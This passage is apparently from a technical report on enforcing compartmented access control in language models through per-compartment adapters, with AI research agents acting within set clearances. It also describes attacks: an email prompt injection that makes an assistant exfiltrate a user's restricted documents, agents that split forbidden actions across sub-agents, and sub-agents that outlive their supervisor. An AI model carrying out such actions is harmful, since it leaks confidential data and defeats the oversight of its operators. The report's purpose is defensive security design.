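The adapters were weak, with a rank of only 2 and one pass through the training data, so the gap would probably be smaller for a well-trained compartment adapter. Even so, they added 8.6 points on the harder questions when the text was also in the prompt. The laboratory may therefore do best to keep the compartment adapters active when it puts documents in the prompt.

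Stronger adapters still did worse than text in the prompt when the system had to combine them. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) trained a rank-64 adapter for each document with Qwen3-8B. Given only the correct document, adapters averaged 64.5 over five sets of questions, compared with 73.6 for text in the prompt. On questions about company accounts, accuracy fell from 34.5% with the adapter for one retrieved document to 4.9% when the adapters for up to three were averaged. As the number of documents grew, accuracy held steady or improved with text in the prompt and with Cartridges, which replace each document with a small trained cache that the server can join to others. Cartridges took less space than the full text but reduced the model's general ability by about 6%.

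If one compartment's facts are in the prompt and the other's are only in an adapter, the model may fail to connect them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* using SHINE, a system in which one network reads a text and generates an adapter for Qwen3-8B. They put each of two facts in the base model, the prompt or the adapter, and asked for the final answer without written reasoning.

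Their first test had a loophole. If the model knew of only one filter, for example, it could answer "Brook" to any question about filters. So they added a second chain with the same relations but different names. In the laboratory example, those names would be Kestrel, Chalk and Dune.

| First fact | Second fact | Correct with one chain | Correct with two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 80.5–82.1% |
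| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 62.9–63.5% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 0.9–1.5% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.5–14.9% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.5–1.9% |

The fall from 96.4% to under 2% shows that a test with one chain can be very misleading. A laboratory testing its own adapters should include at least two runs, two collections and two filters. SHINE's adapters come from a single pass over a text, so an adapter trained for longer might do better, but these results are a good reason to put both compartments' documents in the prompt.

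Zheng and colleagues also gave the model three contradictory answers to the same question, one each from the prompt, the adapter and the base model. It chose the prompt's answer in 57% of cases, the adapter's in 27% and the base model's in 9%. An up-to-date document in the prompt would therefore often override an outdated adapter, but not reliably.

The remaining difficulty is finding the right documents. The researcher's question mentions Heron but not Marl, so a search may return the record of the run and miss the record of the filter. The system may have to read the record of the run and then search for Marl. The news test avoided this step by supplying the correct passages.

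### Asking one adapter at a time

The system could also split the question and keep the adapters separate. It would query the reinforcement-learning adapter for the collection Heron uses, get "Marl", and then query the training-data adapter for the filter that cleaned Marl. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a similar design, in which an agent calls adapters as tools and combines their outputs over several reasoning steps.

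Each adapter then runs alone at full strength and answers the kind of question it was trained on, so merging can't weaken it and the laboratory needs no union adapter. The system has to query the adapters in order. If it sends the whole question to both at once, the training-data adapter lacks the information about which collection Heron uses, and its choice of filter would be a guess. The intermediate answer also carries a secret from one compartment into the prompt for another, which is acceptable here because the researcher has both clearances.

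The adapters' recall limits the chain's accuracy. The single SimpleQA adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues each answered 55% of questions correctly. If two adapters with that accuracy made independent errors, both would be right only about 30% of the time. A wrong first answer could also send the system to the wrong collection, and the final answer might still look plausible. None of these studies measures how well this method works when the facts are divided between compartments, or compares it with a union adapter or with putting documents in the prompt.

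All the tests use short chains of questions with one correct answer. But the researcher may want to know whether stricter filtering generally makes reinforcement-learning runs less stable. Answering that could require dozens of records from each compartment, which is too many for a short chain and perhaps too many for a prompt.

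## Does combining adapters keep the compartments isolated?

Jayaraman and colleagues prove that joint activation, merging and union adapters all meet their formal criterion for access control. This holds regardless of how well the combined model answers, since answer quality and leakage are separate. The proof applies to a simple system with a base model, adapters and a record of who may use which adapter. Adding a router, a search index or a cache can break its assumptions.

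### The argument for isolation

For the researcher, who has clearance for training data and optimisers, the argument needs four premises:

1. The system knows which compartments she may see, and she can't alter that record.
2. Each adapter depends only on the compartments whose documents trained it. A merged adapter depends only on the compartments of the adapters that went into it.
3. The system answers her using only adapters that depend on no compartment outside her clearance set.
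4. Everything else that affects the answer, including the base model, depends on no compartment.

If all four hold, her answer can't depend on reinforcement learning or inference hardware. The argument doesn't depend on what she asks, so it covers every possible prompt. Jayaraman and colleagues want this kind of certainty. They consider probabilistic protections unsatisfactory for access control, including differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record.

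They assume the first premise. The second and third follow from a map between compartments and adapters. During training, each batch of documents comes from one compartment, and the map selects the adapter to update while the others stay switched off. At query time, the same map selects the adapters to load. The fourth premise is easy to overlook because it appears only in the definition of a relevant response. That definition allows a response to use "domain-agnostic" parameters as well as the permitted ones. In the proof, the domain-agnostic parameters are those of the pretrained model.

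The definition is also too loose for union adapters, because it counts every parameter that a compartment's documents changed as belonging to that compartment. Optimiser documents helped to train the researcher's union adapter, so on a literal reading someone cleared only for optimisers could use that adapter. The proof avoids this by applying the rule used for shared parameters in training, which is that the system may load only parameters that no compartment outside the user's set has affected.

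*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that separating restricted knowledge by parameters is impractical because that knowledge is entangled with a model's general abilities. This is a serious problem for anyone dividing a model already trained on everything. Compartment adapters avoid it by separating the documents before training, with some loss of quality.

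The first premise fails if someone steals a credential. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's key-gated system, anyone who obtains a valid key can use the adapter that reveals private data until the operator revokes the key. The operator can then replace the key and refit the small routing network without retraining the base model or the adapters. Shaaban and Elmahallawy treat misuse by a legitimate key holder as out of scope, and no arrangement of adapters could prevent it. Their trained routing network also leaves some uncertainty that a lookup table wouldn't. Even 10,000 trials without an error would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.03%.

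### A merged adapter needs the restrictions of all its compartments

Merging doesn't blend secrets beyond recovery. If the merged update is ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂), anyone who has its weights and also has ΔW₁ can calculate

ΔW₂ = 2ΔW_merged − ΔW₁.

With the two small adapters from the merging example, this gives 2 × diag(1, 0.5) − diag(2, 0) = diag(0, 1), which is exactly the optimisers adapter. A colleague cleared only for training data therefore must not use the merged adapter, even though he is allowed to see half of what went into it. Truncation makes exact recovery harder, but nobody can predict which facts it will remove.

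The same reasoning applies to anything the laboratory computes from several compartments.

| Item | Compartments it depends on | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | Everyone |
| Training-data adapter | Training data | Anyone cleared for training data |
| The researcher's merged or union adapter | Training data and optimisers | Anyone cleared for both |
| Her saved conversations with that adapter | Possibly both | Anyone cleared for both |
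| Mixing weights tuned on all four compartments | All four | Anyone cleared for all four |

Saved conversations are the easiest thing to forget to restrict. An answer about code filtering may contain a detail from the optimisers compartment, and the researcher might paste it into a document that a colleague without that clearance can read. Saved conversations should be restricted by default, but a reviewer with both clearances could release particular answers after checking them.

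### Shared components that depend on secrets

A shared baseline adapter is the largest of these risks. In the experiment by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, each domain's adapter is added to a common baseline adapter, so every user's answers depend on the baseline. They describe it as the repository for "all shared domains". This is safe if everyone may see those domains, but if the baseline learned from restricted compartments, their contents can reach every user, and leaving out a domain adapter doesn't remove them. The baseline alone averaged 0.7% accuracy on three SimpleQA subjects, so it seems to have held few of those facts, though low accuracy can't show that it held none.

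A laboratory can have a common starting point without this risk if it trains the baseline only on public text. The same precaution applies to the penalty that keeps each adapter close to the baseline, because the penalty depends on an estimate, computed from data, of how important each baseline weight is. If those data include restricted documents, one compartment can influence another's adapter through the penalty.

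Routers and mixing weights can also break the fourth premise, though the amount they can reveal varies greatly. Suppose the laboratory tunes its mixing weights on all four compartments and gives the researcher the two weights she needs for each of 32 layers. At 16 bits each, these take up 128 bytes, which is too little to hold a document, although the values might hint at how much the other compartments overlap with hers. A router for two compartments and a public expert has 393,216 parameters and takes up 786 kilobytes, which is enough to hold a lot of text. Both fail the strict isolation test. The laboratory can avoid this by tuning them on public data or only on the compartments in the user's clearance set. It can also use fixed equal weights, which need no tuning.

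A search index carries similar risks. An embedding retains some of its document's meaning, so an index like the one in *AC-LoRA* needs the same protection as the documents. Information can also leak if the system checks clearances only after searching. Suppose it finds the ten documents most similar to the researcher's query, then removes those she isn't cleared to see. If seven came from the reinforcement-learning compartment, only three would be left to set her mixing weights. Adding another reinforcement-learning document could push out one of the three and change her answer, although she never sees the new document.

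Jayaraman and colleagues extend their criterion to retrieval by requiring the retriever to take context only from permitted domains. A router that searches documents should likewise exclude forbidden ones before the search. A separate index for each compartment makes this simple. Even then, the router's choices can depend on forbidden documents if one of its steps is fitted to all compartments at once, as AdapterSwap's method of shortening embeddings is. A laboratory could fit that step to public text instead, though the router would probably choose adapters less accurately.

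The label on a cached merged adapter should give the exact set of compartments it serves and the version of each adapter in it. Jayaraman and colleagues merge adapters in advance and record which set of compartments each merged adapter serves. If a programmer instead labelled a cached merge "pretraining team", a new team member with only one clearance could receive an adapter meant for people with two. The system should also look up the user's clearances at every request, so that someone who loses a clearance can't keep using an old merge. If the laboratory removes a misfiled document from one compartment and retrains that compartment's adapter, it has to delete every cached merge that contains the old version.

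Servers also cache intermediate results. IBM's open-source access-control tool works with llm-d, a system for running language models on many servers. Llm-d offers cache-aware routing, which generally means sending a request to a server that has already processed the same opening text. The cached results depend on the adapter that was used to produce them, so a server must not reuse them for a request with a different adapter. Including the adapter in the cache label prevents such reuse.

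A final check in the software that loads adapters would catch many of these mistakes. Every adapter, router and cached result would include a list of the compartments it depends on, and the loader would reject anything that dep
ends on a compartment outside the user's clearance set. The check depends on accurate lists, so the training software should write them automatically.

### What the distinguishability test measures

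The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) is the main statistical test researchers have applied to these systems. To calculate it, an auditor activates the adapters for one clearance set and collects texts used to train them ("members") and texts used to train the adapters of another set that shares no compartments with the first ("non-members"). A membership-inference test scores each text by how likely it is to be a member. The DDI is the average success of this test over all such pairs of sets.

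The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the tests, Min-K++, scores each text using the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, adjusting for how likely the alternatives were. The table gives its AUC for Llama-3.1-8B in the experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues.

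| Dataset | One compartment | Two, joint activation | Two, merged | Two, union adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPQA | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| RCV1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Jayaraman and colleagues treat high values of the measure as good separation and conclude that access control "remains uncompromised" even when combining adapters lowers quality. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues interpret high values the opposite way. They measured an AUC of about 0.61 for merged adapters and 0.65 for single ones. Because both are above 0.5, they conclude that keeping domains in separate adapters doesn't guarantee privacy, and they recommend adding formal defences such as differentially private training.

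Jayaraman and colleagues assume that the user has clearance for the active compartment, so it does no harm if the model's outputs show that it was trained on that compartment's texts. A high value confirms that the system loaded an adapter trained on the right texts. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues are instead concerned about someone who can query the model but shouldn't learn what was in its training data. For example, a hospital might let a clerk use an adapter trained on patient records without letting him know who the patients are. In a system of compartments, everyone who may use an adapter may also see the documents behind it, so an AUC of 0.61 for the active compartment isn't a leak.

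It also isn't a sign of better privacy than 0.92, because these merged adapters recalled almost nothing, and adapters that learned less leave a weaker trace of their training data. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also suggest that their geometry-aware merge could protect against membership inference, but its AUC was within 0.003 of the plain average's in every comparison.

Joint activation and merging probably score lower than union adapters for the same reason. On RCV1, the AUC for merged adapters fell to 0.84 although nothing had leaked. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the test. Merging scored higher than joint activation on all four datasets with Min-K++, but lower on all four with a simpler test based on average loss.

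The DDI can't show that an inactive compartment is isolated. Suppose a fault loads the reinforcement-learning adapter at a tenth of its strength whenever the researcher logs in. Her permitted texts have a loss of 0.2 per token, and the fault reduces the loss on reinforcement-learning texts from 3.0 to 2.5. Every permitted text still looks more familiar than every forbidden one, so the AUC stays at 1 despite the leak. The AUC would also barely change if one of 1,000 forbidden documents leaked completely and looked as familiar as a typical permitted one. It would fall only from 1 to 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00.

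Members and non-members also come from different subjects. An adapter trained on biology questions may fit new biology questions better than chemistry questions, so a high value doesn't prove that the adapter memorised any particular document.

A laboratory could test the inactive compartment directly. With only the researcher's adapters active, an auditor would compare documents from the reinforcement-learning compartment with similar documents that no adapter has seen. If isolation holds, the AUC should be about 0.5. The two groups must match in subject, style and date, or the test could pick up those differences instead.

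A more sensitive test would compare the server with a second copy that lacks the forbidden adapters. Given the same prompts, both should assign the same probabilities to every next token, apart from rounding. Any larger difference means that the original server used a forbidden adapter. This test would detect the reinforcement-learning adapter at a tenth of its strength, but not a shared router that had already learned from the forbidden compartment, because both copies would include it. For shared parts, the laboratory has to either check the training records or replace the forbidden documents, retrain the part and see whether the answers change.

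### Facts that become more sensitive together

A system can meet the formal criterion and still serve a combination that the laboratory would want to prevent. Suppose the inference-hardware compartment records that the weights of the next model will occupy one terabyte at 8 bits each, so the model has about a trillion parameters. The training-data compartment records that the laboratory has prepared 20 trillion tokens of text for it. A common estimate for a model that uses all its parameters on every token is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

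6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Neither compartment contains this figure, which would tell a competitor roughly how much computing power the laboratory plans to spend.

US Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, addresses this problem for government documents by letting officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The laboratory can apply the same reasoning to its compartments, although they are already restricted, and require a further permission for the combination.

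To do this, the laboratory would keep a list of sensitive combinations as well as a list of clearances. The system would load adapters for a set of compartments T only if the user had clearance for every compartment in T, plus the extra permission for any sensitive combination in T. The rule has to cover larger sets because, if training data and inference hardware are sensitive together, they remain sensitive when optimisers are added.

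The protection is limited because someone with both clearances can load the adapters one at a time and do the multiplication herself. Refusing the combined adapter mainly prevents the model from connecting hundreds of records faster than a person could. If the laboratory doesn't want her to know the conclusion at all, it has to withdraw one of the clearances. The laboratory should apply the same list to retrieval, because a model connects facts from two compartments much better when both are in its prompt.

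### Conflicts of interest and past access

Some combinations of compartments are a problem because they would give their holder a conflict of interest. The Chinese Wall model, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989, came from financial consulting, where one adviser might see the secrets of two competing banks. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, describes its purpose as preventing information flows that create a conflict of interest for individual consultants.

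The Chinese Wall model groups documents by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. Under the reading rule in *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, a person may open a document only if they have already opened documents from the same company or have opened nothing from its conflict class. A new consultant may therefore open any bank's documents, but doing so blocks access to the other banks' documents. These permissions change as the person opens documents, whereas a clearance set normally stays the same until an administrator changes it.

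The invented laboratory would need this rule if two rival chip makers had shared confidential designs with it. It would split inference hardware into two compartments, Chipmaker A and Chipmaker B, and put them in one conflict class. An engineer might be eligible for both, but once she had used the adapter for Chipmaker A, the system would block her from using the one for Chipmaker B.

Loading an adapter should count as opening the whole compartment, because any document in the compartment could affect any answer. A merged adapter that covers both chip makers would break the rule the first time anyone used it. A router that ran both adapters on a query to see which responded more strongly would also break it. The router would have to check the user's history before running either adapter.

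The model also restricts writing, to stop secrets from passing through a third company's files. *The Chinese Wall Policy* allows someone to write to one company's files only if they can't read unsanitised information about any other company. For adapters, writing includes producing documents that will later become training data. Suppose an engineer who has used Chipmaker A's adapter writes a report for the optimisers compartment and mentions a feature of A's chip. The next optimisers adapter may learn it, and a colleague who works with Chipmaker B could then get it from an adapter he is allowed to use.

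The writing rule would stop most useful work if it were applied strictly. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, notes that in the original model a person can get write access to only one object, and only early on. He allows more writing but lets the conflicts change as information moves, which adds more walls. In the laboratory, this could mean accepting the engineer's report into the optimisers compartment and then treating optimisers as in conflict with Chipmaker B. That is less restrictive at first, but after enough reports most compartments might conflict with one chip maker or the other. A reviewer who removed chip details from reports before training would avoid many of these new conflicts.

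*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* states that the original proof has a major flaw, which Lin identified in 1989, so a laboratory shouldn't treat the model as a proven guarantee. Conflict classes can also be too simple. They don't handle the case where Chipmaker A competes with Chipmaker B, and B competes with a third firm, but A and the third firm have no conflict. A list of forbidden pairs handles this case.

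### Which adapter sets to permit

With the hardware compartment split in two, the laboratory has five compartments and 31 possible non-empty sets. Forbidding sets that contain both chip makers' compartments removes eight and leaves 23. Eight of those 23 combine training data with one of the hardware compartments and need the extra permission. The other 15 need only the ordinary clearances. They include the researcher's set, and the research agent's set if the agent works with only one chip maker.

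The laboratory should apply this list before it trains or merges anything, so that an adapter covering both chip makers never exists. But the list alone would let an engineer use Chipmaker A's adapter on Monday and Chipmaker B's on Tuesday, since each is permitted separately. The system therefore has to make several checks at every request:

1. Look up the user's current clearances.
2. Remove any compartment that conflicts with one the user has already used.
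3. Check that the requested set contains only the remaining compartments, is on the permitted list, and has any extra permission it needs.
4. Load only adapters and shared components that depend on no compartment outside the requested set.
5. Record the compartments in the user's history before returning an answer.

If a user requests two conflicting compartments at the same moment, each request could pass the second check before the system records the other, so the system must handle these requests one at a time. For an AI agent, the history must also include any compartment whose information remains in the agent's memory or files.

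## With which clearances should a research agent run?

The invented laboratory's research agent has clearance for optimisers, reinforcement learning and inference hardware. The loader can confirm that every adapter the agent uses is covered by these clearances, but this doesn't determine whether the agent should use all three for every task. A person with the same clearances remembers where she learned something and decides what to tell each colleague. The agent works for many people with different clearances, and its notes and reports remain after the task ends.

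Suppose an engineer cleared for optimisers and reinforcement learning asks the agent to compare 40 past experiments and find the cheapest way to run the next one. A model generates many answers during reinforcement learning, so the cost depends partly on the chips that run it. The task draws on all three of the agent's compartments, but the engineer is cleared for only two.

### Acting for someone with fewer clearances

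This situation is an example of the *confused deputy*, a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held a billing file. Users could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output. If a user named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it, although the user had no permission to change that file.

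*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which an employee asks a language model agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database for its administrative work, but the employee can't, so the agent should refuse. For the same reason, the research agent shouldn't use the hardware adapter to answer the engineer, even though the engineer only wanted to save money.

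Someone can also cause the mistake deliberately. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob. Bob's email contains hidden instructions that make the assistant retrieve documents only Alice may see and conceal their contents in the reply. The attack can work even if people review both messages. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that everyone in an interaction must have permission to see all the content the model uses.

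According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks a permission may ask another agent to act for it, or launch a new agent that has the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that sub-agents may have their own memories and credentials, which makes it harder to keep their permissions within the original request.

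### Unloading an adapter doesn't remove what it wrote

To decide who may read the agent's report, the system has to track what could have influenced it. The *high-water mark*, an old rule from secure computer systems, raises a session's restrictions whenever the session reads something more restricted and never lowers them.

For compartments, let H be the set of compartments that a session has drawn on. It starts empty. When the session loads an adapter or reads a document that depends on a set of compartments D, the system replaces H with H ∪ D. User u may read what the session writes only if H ⊆ S_u. Suppose the agent uses one adapter at a time for the engineer's task:

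| Step | Active adapter | H after the step |
|---|---|---|
| List the experiments | Optimisers | Optimisers |
| Compare their results | Reinforcement learning | Optimisers, reinforcement learning |
| Estimate the cost of generating answers | Inference hardware | All three |
| Write the report | Optimisers | All three |

By the last step, the server has unloaded the hardware adapter, but the session's earlier text is still in the model's context. If the agent noted in the third step that the chips slow down sharply with long answers, it can copy that sentence into the report. The model may even reveal secrets more readily from text in its context than from an adapter. In the earlier test on news articles, it answered far more questions when the passage was in its prompt than when the facts were in adapters.

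Deleting the sentence may not be enough. The agent might have dropped twelve experiments because of what it learned about the chips, and the engineer could infer something about the chips from the experiments that remain. The reliable way to return to a smaller H is to start a new session with an empty context and load only files that the new session is allowed to read.

The order of the steps also affects who may read a report. If the agent saves a report before it loads the hardware adapter, that report depends only on optimisers and reinforcement learning, so the engineer may read it.

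A system can also track individual pieces of text instead of whole sessions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several such designs, including Fides, which attaches confidentiality labels to data and tracks them as the agent works, and CaMeL, which plans the task separately from processing the data. These designs can leave more of an agent's output readable, provided that restricted text never enters the context of the model that writes the report, because any word the model writes after that could depend on the restricted text.

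### Running with every clearance the agent holds

The simplest arrangement is to load all three compartments for every task, preferably as a union adapter. The agent can then connect facts across compartments, but H contains all three from the first word, even if the question turns out to need only one. Only people cleared for all three may read the report, so the engineer who asked for it can't read it unless someone with the authority to release it reviews it first.

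The agent's notes still carry all three restrictions after the task ends, so it mustn't read them when it later works for the researcher cleared for training data and optimisers. If it keeps one notebook and reads it at the start of every task, everything it writes from then on will carry all three as well. The laboratory would need to store the notes by compartment set and open only those that the next task's clearances allow.

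Bhatt and colleagues face a similar trade-off with fine-tuned models. They apply the rule for union adapters to individual documents, so adding documents tends to reduce the number of permitted users. To choose what to train, they look for a group of people and a set of documents that everyone in the group may see. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. Likewise, running the agent with all three of its clearances works when everyone who will read its output also holds all three.

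### Running with what the task needs and the requester may see

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program or person should have only the permissions that the current task requires. An agent also needs a limit based on whom it works for. If N is the set of compartments that the task needs, the agent's effective clearance is

E = N ∩ S_agent ∩ S_requester.

For the comparison of experiments, N contains optimisers, reinforcement learning and inference hardware. The result depends on who asks:

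| Requester | Requester's clearances | Compartments the agent may use |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Optimisers, reinforcement learning | Optimisers, reinforcement learning |
| First researcher | Training data, optimisers | Optimisers |
| Laboratory director | All four | Optimisers, reinforcement learning, inference hardware |
| New employee | None | None, so the base model answers |

If several people will read the report, the system also intersects E with each reader's clearance set. A report for the engineer and the director may therefore draw only on optimisers and reinforcement learning.

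The agent shouldn't log in as the person it works for. In the director's row, this would give the agent the director's clearance for training data, which the agent doesn't hold itself. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise argues that agents need their own identity and shouldn't impersonate users. The system needs to record both the agent's and the user's identity to calculate E and to show later who asked for what.

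For the engineer, the server loads an adapter for optimisers and reinforcement learning. H never grows beyond E, so he may read the report and the whole transcript without review. But the agent has no information about the chips. The system can notify him that the hardware compartment wasn't available. This doesn't break isolation, because the message depends only on the clearance records.

The missing compartment may matter less than it seems. Zhou and Zhang point out that a task's permissions depend on how the agent plans to do it. They propose looking first for a plan that is good enough and stays within the permissions already granted:

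choose a plan π of sufficient quality such that A(π) ⊆ G,

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set granted. If the reinforcement-learning records say how many chip-hours each experiment took, the agent can rank all 40 experiments by cost without knowing how the chips work. It couldn't predict costs on a new chip design, so a request for that would need a further grant. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first, since an agent may have to look around before it knows which plan will work.

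This arrangement could produce many effective clearances, and the laboratory won't have a union adapter for each. When one is missing, the system can use an adapter for a smaller set within E.

When the task ends, the agent can save its notes with the label H. A later session with effective clearance E may open a note only if the note's label is a subset of E. The director's comparison could therefore use the notes from the engineer's task, but the first researcher's could not. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends that stored memory also have a known source, a version history and an expiry date, which would help the laboratory find notes based on a misfiled document.

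If the engineer loses a clearance during the task, the system has to stop the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes this point about long chains of agents, where a check at the start may be out of date before the work finishes. Zhou and Zhang add that withdrawing access prevents future reads but doesn't control information the agent has already stored or sent.

If the agent divides its work among sub-agents, each should have an effective clearance no larger than its parent's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes requiring cryptographic evidence that traces the permissions at every step to a human grant. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that uses trusted input to set a limit for the whole task. Each agent has its own permissions, which CapScope keeps outside the model's context, where text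 can't alter them, and checks at every tool call.

The system has to apply forbidden combinations of compartments to the task as a whole, not just to each sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy only one item and tells two other agents to buy one each. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. Similarly, an agent barred from combining two chip makers' secrets could give each of two sub-agents one maker's compartment and combine their answers.

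### One agent for each compartment

The laboratory can instead start three agents, each with one adapter at full strength, and send their answers to a coordinator that runs on the base model alone. This avoids the quality lost by combining adapters. The engineer may see anything the optimisers and reinforcement-learning agents write, so their answers can go straight to the coordinator. The hardware agent's answer first goes to a reviewer, who might approve the statement that the second of three number formats takes the least compute but remove the measured speeds.

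The engineer can't authorise the hardware agent, because he doesn't hold the hardware clearance. Whoever is responsible for the hardware compartment must give the agent its permission and the reviewer the authority to release text. Otherwise the hardware agent would be another confused deputy, using its clearance on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Questions also need labels. If the coordinator asks the hardware agent how fast the chips run models trained with a particular secret optimiser, it puts a secret from the optimisers compartment into that agent's context. H for that agent then contains both compartments, so the reviewer needs clearance for both, and the agent's notes can no longer go into a hardware-only file.

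A reviewer could miss information hidden in ordinary prose, as in the email attack that Bhatt and colleagues describe. Restricting answers to a fixed form reduces this risk. If the hardware agent may only rank three number formats by cost, each answer is one of six possible rankings and carries at most 2.6 bits of information. A hundred such rankings carry at most 258 bits, or about 32 bytes, whereas one page of free text could hide far more. But Zhou and Zhang warn that a short answer can still have large consequences. A single "yes" might approve sending a confidential draft outside the organisation, so someone still has to decide whether each answer is fit for release.

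A reviewer who carefully checks each answer separately may still miss what the answers reveal together. In a review of 89 sources on agent authorisation, Surapani and colleagues list how to limit this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

The coordinator may also fail to connect facts from different compartments, because it sees only the answers to the questions it asks. For example, no single agent can notice that the experiments with an odd reward pattern all used the same chip setting.

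At the end of the task, each agent's notes stay in its own compartment unless questions have brought in information from another compartment. The coordinator keeps only text that the engineer may read. The system must also shut down the three agents, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents can keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

| | All the agent's clearances | Task and requester's clearances | One agent per compartment |
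|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters loaded | All three, combined | Optimisers and reinforcement learning, combined | One per agent, none for the coordinator |
| Who may read the report | People cleared for all three | People cleared for optimisers and reinforcement learning | The same people, after review of the hardware answer |
| Label on notes | All three | Optimisers and reinforcement learning | Usually one compartment per agent; for the coordinator, optimisers and reinforcement learning |
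| Main drawback | The engineer can't read the result | No hardware knowledge | Review takes time, and connections are easy to miss |

The second arrangement is the best default, because the requester can read the whole report and no one has to review it. When all the report's readers hold all three clearances, this arrangement loads the same adapters as the first, so the laboratory loses nothing. Separate agents are worth the extra work when the answer depends on a compartment that the requester can't enter and the compartment's owner is willing to release a conclusion.

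### Can a model apply the rules itself?

In all these arrangements, ordinary software decides which adapters to load. The laboratory could instead load them all and ask the model to work out what each person may see. One argument for trying this is that simply filtering data by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy, as Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar note in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, a benchmark of how well models respect employees' access rights.

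OrgAccess, another benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model given an employee's permissions and a request correctly decides to grant full, partial or no access. GPT-4.1's F1 scores for the three decisions fell from between 0.72 and 0.86 with one permission to between 0.25 and 0.27 with five. F1 combines how often the model was right when it made a given decision with how often it made that decision when it should have, and a perfect score is 1. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common. A smaller language model wrote most of the test cases, including the expected answers, so some of GPT-4.1's apparent errors may be errors in the test.

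Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, avoided that problem by using database questions, where software can work out the correct decision. They gave each model a policy listing the tables and columns each role could read. The model had to write a database query if the policy allowed it and refuse otherwise. In a second design, another copy of the model checked the query against the policy. They also fine-tuned smaller models on examples from Spider, one of the two sets of databases. The other, BIRD, has more complex databases and longer policies.

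| System | Spider: forbidden requests refused | Spider: refusals that were correct | BIRD: forbidden requests refused | BIRD: refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 91% | 76% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checker | 86% | 89% | 95% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 93% | 94% | 81% | 56% |

GPT-4o-mini alone let 29% of forbidden requests through on Spider, and the checker reduced this to 14%. But when the prompts included worked examples, adding the checker lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 for refusals on Spider from 0.83 to 0.78. Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" but then produced the forbidden query.

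Long policies made every system less reliable. With the checker, F1 on BIRD fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of forbidden requests wrongly allowed rose from 5.5% to 33%. The 33% figure is doubtful, because in the same results the system refused 97% of forbidden requests under long policies. F1 seems to have fallen mainly because the system refused requests that the policy allowed.

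With GPT-4o-mini, the checker raised the average F1 on the hardest OrgAccess cases from 0.20 to 0.25, which is still very low.

Training can work much better when the rules are simpler. In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to write down which permission a question needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match, before answering or refusing. These models refused nearly all unauthorised requests, including those from users who held the wrong permission, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused almost none. On questions about hazardous subjects, attempts to trick the trained models into answering users with the wrong permission succeeded at most 0.27% of the time.

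On general exam questions, the training also gave authorised users answers that were 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate than those from ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model still answered up to 9% of hazardous questions for users with no permissions. Most of the tests required matching a question to a subject label, which is easier than applying several interacting rules.

Li and colleagues also compare their models with the separate adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues, and say the adapters don't fully prevent leaks because they answer some unauthorised questions correctly. But in that comparison, users with no permissions got answers from the base model, and those with the wrong permission got answers from another subject's adapter, so the correct answers could have come from general knowledge or guessing. Li and colleagues' own models hold every subject in one set of weights,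 so a wrong access decision can expose what training added.

None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2026, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a few lines of ordinary code can compare two sets of compartments, and no prompt can change the result, so the laboratory has little reason to give that decision to a model, however capable.

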